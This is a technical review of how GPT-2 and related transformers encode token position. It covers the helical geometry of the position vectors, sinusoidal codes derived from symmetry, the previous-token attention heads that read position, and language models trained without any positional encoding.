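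The first and last position vectors, 0 and 1,023, don't fit the curve. Yedidia left position 0 out of the plots because it was always an outlier. It normally holds a special token that marks the start of a text. Yedidia had no explanation for position 1,023. A possible reason is that its vector receives no training signal. No later token can attend to that position, and its own prediction isn't scored if training scores only predictions whose next token lies within the same 1,024 tokens.

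The first 100 positions also behave differently in OpenAI's models, where the early end of the helix looks frayed. When Yedidia removed these positions and repeated the analysis, the fraying disappeared and three dimensions captured a substantially larger share of the variance. The analysis picks the best three dimensions for the vectors it is given, so the early positions must partly use other directions. A separate plot of the first 100 showed them spaced further apart than later ones. The output-layer explanation predicts this extra detail near the start, since the odds of the next token should depend on position mainly there. But attention could also benefit from this detail, and the Stanford models changed very little when Yedidia removed the same positions.

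### Keeping position apart from the words

GPT-2 adds the position vector to the token vector, so the two could interfere. Yedidia found that the token vectors vary little in the three dimensions of the helix. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, reports that the cosine similarity between a token vector and a position vector is at most 0.15, where 0 means a right angle and 1 the same direction. That maximum came from a "glitch token", a vocabulary entry on which the model behaves oddly. The sum therefore keeps information about word and position almost separate.

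The pattern continues into the middle layers. Ning and colleagues ran a GPT-2 model on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens from old books and averaged the activations at each position over passages and middle layers, which removes most of the effect of the words. They plotted the first six principal components in pairs, and all 15 plots showed a clear pattern across positions, so the curve extends into more than three dimensions. They call the model GPT-2 Large but say it has 12 blocks, as GPT-2 small does, so it is unclear which of the two they plotted.

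Gibson also measured the length of the position vectors in GPT-2 small, medium and large, and found that it varies only moderately after the first 100 positions. The points of the helix therefore lie close to a sphere centered on the origin.

### Where the pattern weakens or vanishes

Like GPT-2, some other models have a table of learned position vectors. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, computed the cosine similarity between every pair of position vectors in several such models, then averaged the similarities for each distance between positions. For vectors on a helix, the similarity oscillates with distance, falling and rising once per turn.

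| Model | Training text | Similarity of position vectors as distance grows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, all sizes | Web text | Smooth, strong oscillation |
| Galactica 125M and 1.3B | Academic papers | Oscillation |
| Galactica 6.7B | Academic papers | Closer to a simple decline |
| OPT 350M | General text | Oscillation like GPT-2's |
| OPT 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B and 6.7B | General text | No clear oscillation |
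| CodeParrot 110M | Python code | Oscillation that differs from GPT-2's |
| CodeParrot 1.5B | Python code | Different again from both |
| GPT-2 design, 124M, retrained | Neuroscience articles | Weak decline over about 450 positions, then slightly negative, then back to zero |

In most of these models, the vectors of nearby positions are more similar than those of distant ones, but the oscillation is much less common. Luo and Love find no clear explanation for it and suggest it may be an artefact of training. GPT-2 XL oscillates in their analysis but has no clear helix in Yedidia's. The two results are compatible if its vectors turn in more than three dimensions, because a three-dimensional plot would then miss part of the motion.

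The amount of training each position receives may also affect how clean the curve is. Google's BERT, which learns to fill in missing words, has noisier position vectors than GPT-2, particularly past position 128, according to *positional encoding visualization* (2022). BERT's developers ran 90% of the training steps on sequences of 128 tokens, so the vectors for later positions received far fewer updates.

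Helices also appear outside GPT-2. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* shows one in a small, separately trained model, again with outliers at positions 0 and 1,023. The vector for position 1,023 lies near the centre of the plot, as one would expect if it had received little training. The model has no feed-forward layers, so a helix can form without them. Its position vectors can affect predictions only through attention or by passing straight to the unembedding.

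*The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (2023) describes a transformer with 128 numbers per token whose input encoding spreads position over many dimensions. The vectors at the end of the encoding stage, averaged over 1,000 random sentences, form a clean helix in three dimensions. This network produced its helix from a different kind of input rather than learning one in a table. The averaging assumes that word content is unrelated to position, which is only approximately true of whole sentences because they tend to begin and end in typical ways.

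### Why a straight line would work badly

A straight line is the simplest way to encode token order, but an attention head that reads position from it can favour only one end of the range of positions it can attend to, so it can't single out the previous token.

The code doesn't have to be circular to solve this problem, but it does have to curve. Suppose that the vector for position t contains both t and t². For a token at position i, a head can then compute the score

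−(i − 1 − j)² = −(i − 1)² + 2(i − 1)j − j²

for each earlier position j. The first term on the right is the same for every j, so it has no effect on the softmax. The rest is the dot product of a query (2(i − 1), −1) and a key (j, j²), which linear maps with added constants can produce. The score is 0 for the previous token, −1 for its two neighbours and −4 for the tokens two places from it. The head therefore attends to the previous token at every i, and the code never repeats.

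This parabola's second coordinate reaches a million at position 1,000, so the position would overwhelm the word. A straight line has the same problem to a lesser degree. If 1,024 points lie on a line with neighbours one unit apart, the ends are about 511 units from the centre. The same points, with the same spacing, fit on a helix with a radius of 10 that makes about 16 turns and rises one unit per turn, so points directly above each other are also one unit apart. No point on this helix is more than 13 units from the centre.

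Small position vectors have two advantages. Training methods that penalise large weights favour them, and they leave more of the activation's length for the words. LayerNorm makes the second advantage more important, because it rescales each token's vector to a standard size before the attention heads read it. Gibson calculates that if the token vector e and the position vector p are at right angles, the word's part of the rescaled vector has length |e| / √(|e|² + |p|²). With |e| = 3 and |p| = 4, this length is 0.6, and it stays the same at every position if |p| is constant. If |p| grew to 40 later in the text, the length would fall to 0.07, making the same word much weaker there.

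LayerNorm also pushes the later positions on a line closer together. If position t is encoded as the vector (t, 10), where the constant 10 stands for everything that doesn't depend on position, rescaling preserves only the vector's angle. Positions 0 and 10 are then 45° apart, but positions 500 and 1,000 are less than 1° apart. Without the constant, all positive positions would become identical.

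A helix could be useful if the model benefits from treating every shift in position the same way. Of the fixed maps for shifts that the Jane Street analysis allows, only rotations preserve the length of every vector. A code with fixed shifts and constant length must therefore consist of circles, and it needs more than one speed to distinguish positions a full turn apart. A slow circle that makes less than half a turn over 1,024 positions looks like a steady rise, and a faster circle adds loops, so together they look like a helix in three dimensions. GPT-2's vectors meet these conditions only approximately, and the argument does not show that training produced the helix because it is useful in this way.

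### Sines and cosines from distance alone

We can also derive sines and cosines from the similarity between positions, without assuming that lengths stay constant or that shifts are fixed maps. Let f(d) be the dot product that two position vectors should have when they are d places apart, the same in both directions. Let S be the square table with f(s − t) in row s and column t. For now, assume the n positions form a ring, so that the last is next to the first.

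Take a wave cos(ωt) that completes a whole number of cycles around the ring, and multiply it by S. Row s of the result is

Σₜ f(s − t) cos(ωt) = Σ_d f(d) cos(ω(s − d))
= cos(ωs) · Σ_d f(d) cos(ωd) + sin(ωs) · Σ_d f(d) sin(ωd).

The last sum is zero, because f(d) equals f(−d) while the sine changes sign. What remains is the original wave, multiplied by the number

λ(ω) = Σ_d f(d) cos(ωd).

The same steps give the same λ for sin(ωt). The waves are therefore the eigenvectors of S (the vectors that S only scales), and the factors λ are its eigenvalues.

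A standard theorem of linear algebra completes the argument. If the vectors may have only k dimensions, the dot products that come closest to S in squared error use the k eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues. Each sine–cosine pair that survives gives position t the two coordinates

√(2λ/n) · (cos ωt, sin ωt),

which is a circle. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) uses this derivation to explain a curved representation of character counts.

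Consider, for example, a ring of eight positions where the target is 1 for a position with itself, 0.5 for direct neighbours and 0 otherwise. Here λ = 1 + cos ω, which gives 2, 1.71, 1, 0.29 and 0 for waves with zero to four cycles. Three dimensions hold the constant and the one-cycle pair, which together form a circle. Five dimensions also hold the two-cycle pair.

| Distance | Target | Best fit, 3 dimensions | Best fit, 5 dimensions |
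|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.18 | 0.07 |

The five-dimensional fit drops below zero and rises again, although the target does neither. These ripples, known as ringing, come from leaving out the fast waves. The dot products in the two-layer attention-only model also fall with distance and then oscillate. So at least some of the oscillation that puzzled Luo and Love could come from representing position in few dimensions. If so, larger models should oscillate less because they have more dimensions. The Galactica models do, but GPT-2 XL still oscillates and the smallest OPT model doesn't, so size can't be the whole explanation.

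An attention head may attend to the previous token but never the next one, so its scores must depend on direction. For such a target, the sine sum above is nonzero. Multiplying by S then also rotates each sine–cosine pair within its own plane. Queries and keys can therefore use the same circles, with one rotated relative to the other.

Text has two ends, however, so its positions don't form a ring. *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* (2020) shows how to place the n × n table in the corner of a 2n × 2n table that does wrap around. The original table still breaks down exactly into sines and cosines, but there are twice as many waves as positions. They therefore can't all be eigenvectors of the original table, and keeping the largest few is no longer guaranteed to be the best choice. The ring remains a good approximation when the similarity fades over a distance much shorter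 than the text.

Xin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weierstrass Positional Encoding for Vision Transformers*, likewise conclude that periodic functions are optimal under a standard criterion for attention that depends only on displacement. They use the result to justify the design of a new encoding for image patches, and it doesn't show what encodings models learn in training.

### Circles from word statistics

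Two papers from 2026 show that symmetry of this kind can produce such geometry in models trained on real text, though for words instead of positions. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, study word embeddings, which are vectors that simple models learn from how often words occur near each other. In these models, the dot product of two word vectors approximates

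log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))],

where P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur together and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. This quantity takes the place of the target table S.

How often the names of two months co-occur, relative to their frequencies, depends mainly on how many months apart they are. January and February, for example, score about the same as November and December. The table for the twelve months is therefore close to the ring above, and the theory predicts that their vectors form a circle. Karkada and colleagues found the circle in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models. It remained even when they deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the statistics. They attribute this to the many other seasonal words, such as "ski", which still carry information about the time of year.

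Years of history, like positions in a text, do not wrap around. Karkada and colleagues solve this case for a similarity that decays exponentially with distance. The principal components are still sines and cosines, but each frequency now appears only once, so the result is an open, rippled curve. The slowest component completes between half a cycle and one cycle over the whole range.

Their theory also explains why a linear probe can read a coordinate from waves that rise and fall. The probe takes a weighted sum of the waves that approximates a straight line, as a Fourier series does. For many evenly spaced points, the slowest sine–cosine pair accounts for 61% of the variance in the coordinate, and the five slowest pairs together account for 89%. This sinusoidal geometry could therefore make position linearly decodable even if the model doesn't use any direction as a counter.

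Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the result to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. They first rederived the circle of months from 17 million words of Wikipedia. The predicted and measured positions of the months had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 over the first four components, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the labels. They then studied 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. The chord statistics stay nearly the same when one transposes all the chords or exchanges major and minor by inversion. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one for major and one for minor chords, and the measured vectors matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

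### From words to positions

Neither paper studies GPT-2's position vectors, so applying these results to them is an inference. For words, researchers can measure the symmetry in the text and then check the predicted geometry. Position vectors have no obvious counterpart to the co-occurrence table, because positions don't co-occur in text as words do.

Cirrincione proposes an explanation for sinusoidal position vectors. Each position in a collection of texts has its own distribution of words, and in a good encoding the distance between two position vectors would match the difference between their word distributions. If that difference depends only on how many tokens separate the positions, the best encoding is approximately sinusoidal. But a pretrained BERT model's position vectors hardly followed this rule. On a set of short film-review sentences, the correlation between vector distances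 and differences in word distribution was only 0.17. The proposal fits GPT-2 even less well if its training sequences began at random points in longer documents, because every position would then have nearly the same distribution of words.

A more plausible counterpart is how useful it is to attend from one position to another. If the useful patterns depend mostly on distance, as they do for a phrase that can occur anywhere in a text, the symmetry argument applies to attention scores. But training doesn't fit the dot products of position vectors to a target table. The model applies query and key maps to the vectors before computing the scores, and these maps can stretch or shrink any direction, so the scores don't determine the shape of the curve.

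The symmetry argument also doesn't determine the number of loops. If similarity simply fades with distance, λ is largest for the slowest waves. When the sequence has open ends, the three slowest waves all have different frequencies, so they can't form a helix, which needs two waves of the same frequency. The argument would account for GPT-2's vectors only if the target gave extra weight to a particular faster wave. The oscillation in the vectors' cosine similarities shows that such a wave is present, but it can't explain the helix because it is another measurement of the same structure.

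Yedidia left open why a helix would be the most natural way for GPT-2 to represent position. Yedidia suggested that circular patterns might be easy for transformers to encode, since a network trained on modular arithmetic had learned to use trigonometric functions, but added that this could be a coincidence because modular arithmetic is much more clearly periodic than token order in text.

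## How GPT-2's attention heads use the position vectors

The attention heads that read GPT-2's position vectors are better evidence of how the model uses them than the vectors' shape is. Previous-token heads, which attend mainly to the token just before the current one, are especially useful evidence. They help a model put words in order and join word pieces such as "sap" and "iens" into "sapiens". In August 2023, Yedidia studied how these heads find the previous token in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting both from 0, so L4H11 is the last head in the fifth layer.

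Of the 144 heads, 69 attend more to the previous token, on average, than to the token at any other distance. Most do so only weakly, but L2H2 and L3H3 give the previous token about twice as much attention as all other tokens combined, and L4H11 gives it about a hundred times as much.

### Blurring the position table

GPT-2 doesn't seem to need a different vector for each position. This is evidence against the simplest hypothesis, that a head at position 50 uses position vector 50 to find the key that contains position vector 49. Yedidia averaged the position vectors in groups of 5, 10 or 20, so that all the positions in a group had the same vector, and the model's output hardly changed. Performance began to break down only with groups of 50 to 100. On a prompt that led the model to repeat a phrase, it predicted the correct next word with more than 99% probability both before and after the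 averaging, even when Yedidia put "orange" before "apple" in the phrase to be copied. L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 also attended to almost the same tokens as before.

Averaging the position vectors does little damage partly because they lie on a smooth curve. The mean of ten neighbouring vectors is close to each of them, so the averaged vectors still give a token's approximate position, though they can't be used to tell which of two neighbouring tokens came first.

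Information about token order can come from the causal mask. Two tokens with the same position vector still have different sets of earlier tokens to attend to, so early heads can write different results at each. Yedidia tested whether L4H11 relies on what earlier heads write by preventing every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted L4H11's attention, although the position vectors were intact. The exact vectors were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for L4H11's normal attention. However, the test doesn't isolate information about order, because the blocked connections also carry information about the preceding word.

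### The position signal after the first layer

To find the position signal in later layers, Yedidia gave the model a prompt of one token repeated 1,024 times. Because every token is the same, the residual stream depends only on position once its mean over positions is subtracted. Yedidia calls the results extended positional embeddings. Before the first layer, they are the position vectors, apart from a constant. The choice of repeated token made almost no difference.

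By layer 2, the extended vectors form a different helix in almost the same three-dimensional subspace as the input helix. The angles between the two subspaces are 8, 9 and 10 degrees, where 0 would mean they coincide. But a linear map fitted to the input helix would give wrong positions at layer 2, because the curve inside the subspace has changed.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* provides causal evidence that later heads use a processed form of the position vectors. Across 300 texts of 40 tokens each, tokens in the second half of a text give the first token, at position 0, an average of 56% of their attention in layers 4 to 11. The experimenters added the first feed-forward layer's response to a position vector to the vector itself, then swapped the sums for positions 0 and 1. This reduced attention to position 0 to 6% of its normal level, while swapping only the original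 vectors at the same point in the network left it at 99%.

Some attention heads also write position information. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, identify four such heads in layer 1 and one in layer 2. For a given word, a linear function of the current token's position vector explains 61–67% of the variance in these heads' output. Three of the heads attend mostly to the first token, by an amount that changes smoothly with the current position. Each therefore adds a fixed vector scaled by an amount that depends on the current position, so it can write position without copying it from another token.

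This second position code lies mostly outside the subspace of the input vectors. The ten main directions of the input code account for 0.2% to 19% of the variance in each head's positional output. This can be consistent with the small angles Yedidia found, because those angles compare only the three directions with the most variance.

Adler and colleagues then removed the 20 dimensions that hold most of the new code from the five heads' outputs. The next-token loss rose by 0.0117, compared with 0.0003 when they removed the same dimensions from other layer-1 heads and 0.0011 for 20 random dimensions. Attention changed most in layer 2, so heads there read the new code. The effect on predictions was small, and was greatest for tokens inside numbers. The intervention also removes the code from the input to feed-forward layers and the unembedding, so it doesn't show how much of the increase in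 loss comes from attention.

### How L2H2 finds the previous token

Yedidia found that L2H2's query points along the tangent, the curve's direction at the current position. A query that pointed straight at one location on the curve would give neighbouring locations almost the same score.

On a circle that turns 4° per position, a speed chosen for illustration, a token k places back lies 4k° behind the current one. A query pointing at the current location gives that token a score of cos(4k°), and a query along the forward tangent gives it −sin(4k°).

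| Token | Query at the point | Query along the tangent |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.998 | 0.070 |
| Current token | 1.000 | 0 |
| Previous token | 0.998 | −0.070 |
| Two places back | 0.990 | −0.139 |
| Five places back | 0.940 | −0.342 |

Neighbouring tokens differ by only 0.002 in the middle column but by 0.070 in the last, almost thirty times as much. The larger gap matters because word information leaks into the position directions and could easily hide a small gap.

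The tangent query gives later tokens higher scores, so on its own it would favour the next token. The causal mask removes that token and everything after it. The current token would then score highest, but L2H2 also gives low scores to tokens that match the current word, so the previous token gets the highest score.

Suppose the query vector is long enough for the scaled score to fall by 1 with each step back. Without self-suppression, the current token gets 63% of the attention and the previous token 23%. If self-suppression subtracts 4 from the current token's score, they get 3% and 61%. The 61% is close to the two-thirds that L2H2 gives the previous token in practice. When the same word occurs twice in a row, the head suppresses both copies, and Yedidia saw the pattern fail at repeated tokens.

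At 4° per position, the token 45 places back is half a turn away and scores 0, which is higher than the previous token's −0.070. The circle therefore needs a second component that rises steadily with position, as in the worked helix example.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found both the linear and the helical component in GPT-2's first layer by analysing the weights alone. They expanded each attention score into separate terms for words and positions. One term comes from the query bias, a constant vector that the head adds to every query, and rises with position almost everywhere. Another compares the two tokens' position vectors and goes up and down in waves. After the softmax, the sum of these two terms favours nearby tokens, and the waves almost disappear. For head L0H7, this prediction resembled the head's average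 attention on real text at position 500. The prediction did not match for L0H1, whose scores depend mainly on matching words.

The query-bias term reads position along the same direction for every token, so first-layer heads use position linearly, as a quantity that grows along one direction.

### How L4H11 combines earlier signals

L4H11's scores before the softmax peak at the previous token, whereas L2H2's rise towards the current token and then dip. Yedidia concludes that L4H11 collects signals from six earlier heads (L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7), all of which suppress the current token. For example, an earlier head could copy information about the previous word into the current token's residual stream, and L4H11 could then use it to find that word.

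Yedidia averaged the extended position vectors in groups of ten just before each head. This blurring badly disrupted L2H2 but barely affected L4H11. Blurring the input table had little effect on L2H2 because the head reads the later signal, which the early layers can sharpen again.

Yedidia also edited L4H11's attention to see whether later layers use its output. In the test prompt, "turtle" followed "ninja", and when "ninja" appeared again, GPT-2 predicted "turtle" with 99% probability. Such copying depends on induction heads, which attend to an earlier token if the word before it matches the current word. Yedidia changed L4H11's attention to mark "pirate" instead of "turtle" as the word after "ninja", and doubled the head's output. The model then gave "pirate" a probability of 65% and "turtle" 26%.

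Without the doubling, the edit made little difference. Yedidia suggests that later layers also use the earlier heads' signals and that the stronger output outweighed them. The result shows that L4H11 can influence copying, but a test on a single prompt with an unnaturally strong signal doesn't establish how much the model normally depends on this head.

### What position contributes to attention

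Previous-token heads need fine distinctions between neighbouring positions, but most first-layer heads don't. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) separates each key into a position part and a word part. The position part gives a positional kernel, which is the set of attention weights the head would have if every token were identical. The head's actual weights are the kernel weights, each multiplied by a factor for the word, then rescaled to add up to 1. If the kernel weights for three tokens are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the word factors are 1, 4 and 1, the final weights are 0.26, 0.63 and 0.11.

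LayerNorm makes the split approximate. Gibson compared the approximation with the true attention on 100 web texts and found that the approximation typically put about 5% of the attention on the wrong tokens.

First-layer kernels fall into three types:

- L0H3, L0H4 and L0H7 strongly favour the last few tokens.
- L0H5 and L0H11 spread attention almost evenly.
- The other seven heads favour nearby tokens, but their attention falls off slowly.

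In Yedidia's quick look at the averaging results for all heads, L0H4 and L0H7 also appeared to depend most on exact position vectors. An error of ten places makes little difference for a head that spreads its attention over hundreds of tokens. Gibson shows that six of the heads whose attention decays slowly produce an approximate summary of the surrounding words. Some feed-forward units use this summary to respond to broad features of the text, such as British or American spelling.

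The kernels have roughly the same shape at different positions and depend only weakly on the current word. GPT-2 therefore learns attention that depends mostly on the distance between tokens, although it receives only their absolute positions. This supports the premise of the symmetry argument for sinusoidal codes.

### Measuring the distance to a repeated word

Heads can also copy position information from one token to another. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* studies L0H5, which attends to copies of the current word. If a word occurs at positions 200 and 500, the head at position 500 divides its attention about equally between them and copies the average of their position vectors. The effect of a copied position vector on several feed-forward units changes approximately linearly with position, so the average has about the same effect as the vector for position 350.

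Most other first-layer heads attend to recent tokens, so they supply roughly the current position, 500 in this example. A feed-forward unit can take the difference between this signal and the position of the earlier copies, and so respond to how far back the copies are. In unit 1168, an average distance of 100 positions raises the activation by about 1.0. The unit responds mostly to words that recur occasionally rather than constantly. This calculation treats the feed-forward layer's LayerNorm as linear. It is unclear whether later layers use the unit's output.

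Measuring distance this way requires a direction along which position grows steadily over a long range. In *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally*, Gibson describes a method for short distances that works on a bent curve. The method places reference points along the curve, each with two feed-forward units that respond only when the current token is nearby. One unit adds the displacement between two tokens to its input and the other subtracts it. Taking the difference between their outputs gives the displacement and cancels any noise they share.

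The 4° circle shows why several reference points are necessary. Positions 2 and 5 lie at 8° and 20°, so they differ by sin 20° − sin 8° = 0.203 along the tangent at 0°. One step near the reference point covers 0.070 along this tangent, so the estimated distance is 2.9, close to the true value of 3. Positions 15 and 18 are also 3 apart, but they lie at 60° and 72°, and the same tangent gives an estimate of only 1.2. A tangent at 60° gives 3.0.

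The method fails if parts that are far apart along the curve come close together, and longer texts need more reference points. Gibson offers it as a simplified version of something GPT-2 appears to do, but doesn't test it on the model.

### Separating position from context

The extended vectors come from unnatural prompts, so they might not describe ordinary text. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, avoid this problem by averaging activations from 6,400 sequences. They split each activation into four parts:

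- The global mean is the average over all sequences and positions.
- The position part is the average at one position, minus the global mean.
- The context part is the average over one sequence, minus the global mean.
- The residual is everything that remains, including most information about individual words.

In GPT-2, the position part forms a smooth curve in almost every layer. It is nearly at right angles to the context part, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.05. The curve keeps its shape on computer code, which suggests that it isn't specific to one kind of text.

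Song and Zhong then split the attention scores in the same way. In a head that attends to neighbouring tokens, the interaction between the two position parts dominates. For attention to identical words or to words the model is about to copy, the interaction between the non-position parts dominates, so induction heads don't appear to work by remembering fixed distances. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the position-only score is highest at the current token, among the tokens the mask allows, for over 80% of positions. Rising scores like those L2H2 uses are therefore common.

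For most of GPT-2's heads, the matrix that combines the query and key maps has a diagonal part and a small block that acts on about 20 position directions. Attention can therefore use position through linear maps, though the weights alone don't show how much the model's predictions depend on it.

The position part also shrinks toward the output. Song and Zhong measure its size along its strongest direction, relative to that of the activations as a whole. On web text the ratio is 0.97 after eight layers, 0.48 after eleven and 0.08 after the last. They suggest that position is no longer necessary once only the output layer remains. The shrinkage is hard to reconcile with the view that the output layer is the main reason for a strong position signal. But a small signal can still influence predictions, so the output layer may still make some use of position.

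### How much of the helix the heads need

Reading along a tangent requires only a curve that is nearly straight over short distances. A long arc or a parabola would work too, so L2H2's behavior is no reason to prefer a helix. Adler and colleagues found a code of this kind, in which the main component of each head's positional output changes steadily between positions 8 and 191 while a smaller one traces an arc. Layer-2 heads can use this code even though it doesn't complete a turn.

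Smoothness is useful to the attention heads because one linear map can then work for many neighbouring positions. Song and Zhong found that this smoothness depends on the task. When they trained a small transformer to add numbers, its position part was visibly broken up. The ten lowest frequencies explained about 50% of the structure in its position similarities, compared with over 99% in GPT-2. Addition probably depends more on attending to particular digits than on attending to nearby tokens.

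Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2 small. The broad findings about processed position signals and distance-based attention are based on hundreds or thousands of texts. Yedidia's account of L2H2 and L4H11 comes from an informal post and relies on a few prompts. It is well supported for these heads, but it doesn't show that other models find the previous token the same way.

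## Language models trained without positional encoding

GPT-2 takes a vector for each position as input, so the position signal in its later layers could be left over from that input. In a model without position vectors, any positional information in the activations must come from the model's own computation. Researchers have trained such language models since at least 2019. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, notes that models with 12, 24 and 42 layers already performed well that year, although many later papers credit the finding to work from 2022 and 2023. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) also looked for position in the activations.

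### Performance with and without an encoding

Haviv and colleagues trained models of four sizes on an excerpt from the Pile, a large collection of English text. They compared four versions of each size: one without positional encoding, one with learned position vectors like GPT-2's, one with sinusoids and one with ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. The table gives each model's perplexity, the exponential of its next-token loss, on held-out text. A perplexity of 13 corresponds to an even choice among 13 tokens.

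| Parameters | No encoding | Learned vectors | Sinusoids | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 22.15 | 22.04 | 21.49 | 19.94 |
| 350 million | 16.87 | 16.84 | 16.58 | 15.66 |
| 760 million | 14.29 | 14.21 | 14.04 | 13.53 |
| 1.3 billion | 13.10 | 13.05 | 12.93 | 12.51 |

In the largest models, leaving out the learned position vectors raised perplexity only from 13.05 to 13.10. Models without positional encoding had the highest perplexity at every size, though their gap to ALiBi shrank from 2.21 to 0.59 as the models grew. But in the largest model, the gap widened from 0.33 to 0.81 as sequences lengthened from 256 to 2,048 tokens.

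The result depends on the causal mask. Haviv and colleagues also trained masked language models, which fill in missing words, like BERT, and have no causal mask. On sequences of 128 tokens, perplexity was 4.06 with learned position vectors and 147.18 without any positional encoding. Without the encoding, the model receives only an unordered collection of words, which is a poor guide to the word missing from a particular place.

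### A non-linear probe for position

To test whether the model without positional encoding contains position information, Haviv and colleagues trained a separate probe on the activations after each layer of the 1.3-billion-parameter models. Each probe predicted a token's position out of 1,024 possibilities. On the model without positional encoding, the first-layer probe did no better than chance. Within four layers the probes could read position, and in the middle layers their average error was about the same as on the model with learned position vectors. All the models lost much of this information in their last layers. Song and Zhong found that GPT-2's position part also shrinks towards the output.

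The probes were two-layer networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, so they show that position is decodable but not that it is linearly decodable. Two later studies of models without positional encoding also used ReLU probes, and it is hard to find a published linear probe for position in a language model with no positional encoding at all. The closest equivalent is in *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), which fits linear classifiers to predict an item's place in a list of 20, but does so in rotary models and in a model that only partly lacks positional encoding.

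Haviv and colleagues also tested whether word order matters to the model's predictions. They took a model trained on Wikipedia text, picked one token at random in each of 100 inputs, shuffled everything before it and measured the loss in predicting it. The average loss rose from about 4 to about 11, compared with 12.5 for a uniform guess over the vocabulary of more than 267,000 words. The model clearly depends on word order. But shuffling also breaks up the phrases in the text, so the test doesn't show that the model uses the index that the probe recovers.

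There is some evidence that a token's exact position matters little late in a text. The probe became less accurate further into the sequence, but when Haviv and colleagues divided the 1,024-token inputs into eight segments, the model without positional encoding performed about as well as the one with learned position vectors, or slightly worse, in every segment.

### How the causal mask reveals position

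Haviv and colleagues conjecture that a causal model can count the tokens that each token can attend to. A single attention head can do this if one token carries a marker. Suppose the head attends evenly, and its value is 1 for the BOS token at position 0 and 0 for every other token. At position i the head averages i + 1 values, one of which is 1, so it outputs 1/(i + 1). The last column below lists the positions that remain possible if the output is uncertain by 0.001 in either direction.

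| Position i | Output | Drop to the next position | Possible positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.0091 | 9 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.000099 | 90 to 110 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.000097 | 91 to 111 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 499 and all later ones |

The outputs are exact in principle, but late positions become almost identical, which fits the probe's loss of accuracy.

The output is also far from linear in i. The best linear function of it accounts for about 65% of the variance in position over the first 10 positions, but only 6% over the first 1,024. A feed-forward layer after the head can straighten the curve by approximating the reciprocal with many short linear pieces. The pieces have to be steep, because a change of 0.0001 in the head's output corresponds to about 0.01 positions near position 9, one position near 99 and 100 positions near 999. The feed-forward layer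 therefore magnifies any error along with the signal and can't restore lost precision.

*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) cites a 2023 proof by Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues that the first layer can reconstruct positions exactly and that later layers can imitate an explicit encoding. The proof uses the construction above. All tokens share a constant coordinate that gives them the same key, so attention is spread evenly. Only the BOS token has a second coordinate that the values read. After the feed-forward layer computes the position, a head in the next layer can use the query (1, −i) and the key (j, 1), whose dot product is j − i.

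This attention score falls by one for every step back from the current token, a linear decrease like the one ALiBi's penalty produces. Because the score depends on position along a single direction, the head can only give more weight to later tokens and can't single out the previous one. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

The construction needs the marked token. *StableMask* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2024) points out that if all input vectors are identical, the outputs are identical, because attention weights add up to 1 and a weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. The paper makes this point about relative encodings, but it also applies to models with no positional encoding. A prompt that repeats one token revealed GPT-2's extended position vectors, but it would produce the same activation at every position in such a model.

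Without positional encoding, a model needs at least two layers to detect the order of earlier words. In the first layer, "man" attends to the same three words in "dog bites man" and "bites dog man", so its update is the same. By the second layer, "bites" has combined with "dog" in the first sentence but only with itself in the second, so the update to "man" can differ. Irie uses this argument to explain why one-layer models need an encoding and deeper ones don't. In the 2019 models, the first layer attended mainly to the current token, while the second spread its attention evenly over the context, as the counting head does.

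### Position in an untrained network

A counting head needs the right weights, but some positional information appears even in an untrained network. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) fed random vectors in place of tokens to a 12-layer network with random, frozen weights and no positional encoding. They then trained a two-layer ReLU probe to predict each vector's position in a sequence of 512. The probe's average error was lower than the 128 positions that result from always guessing the middle, and it fell as the number of layers increased.

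Chi and colleagues attribute this to averaging. Small random weights give small attention scores, so the attention weights after the softmax are nearly equal. The output at position i is then approximately the mean of i + 1 independent random vectors with expected value zero. These vectors partly cancel, so the variance of their mean is proportional to 1/(i + 1).

The output's length follows the same function of position that the counting head's output follows along a fixed direction. At position 99, the output is typically a tenth as long as at position 0, and it may point in any direction. Averaged over many inputs, its component along any given direction is zero at every position, so the best linear probe would predict the same position for every token. A ReLU probe can succeed because it can measure the output's length regardless of sign.

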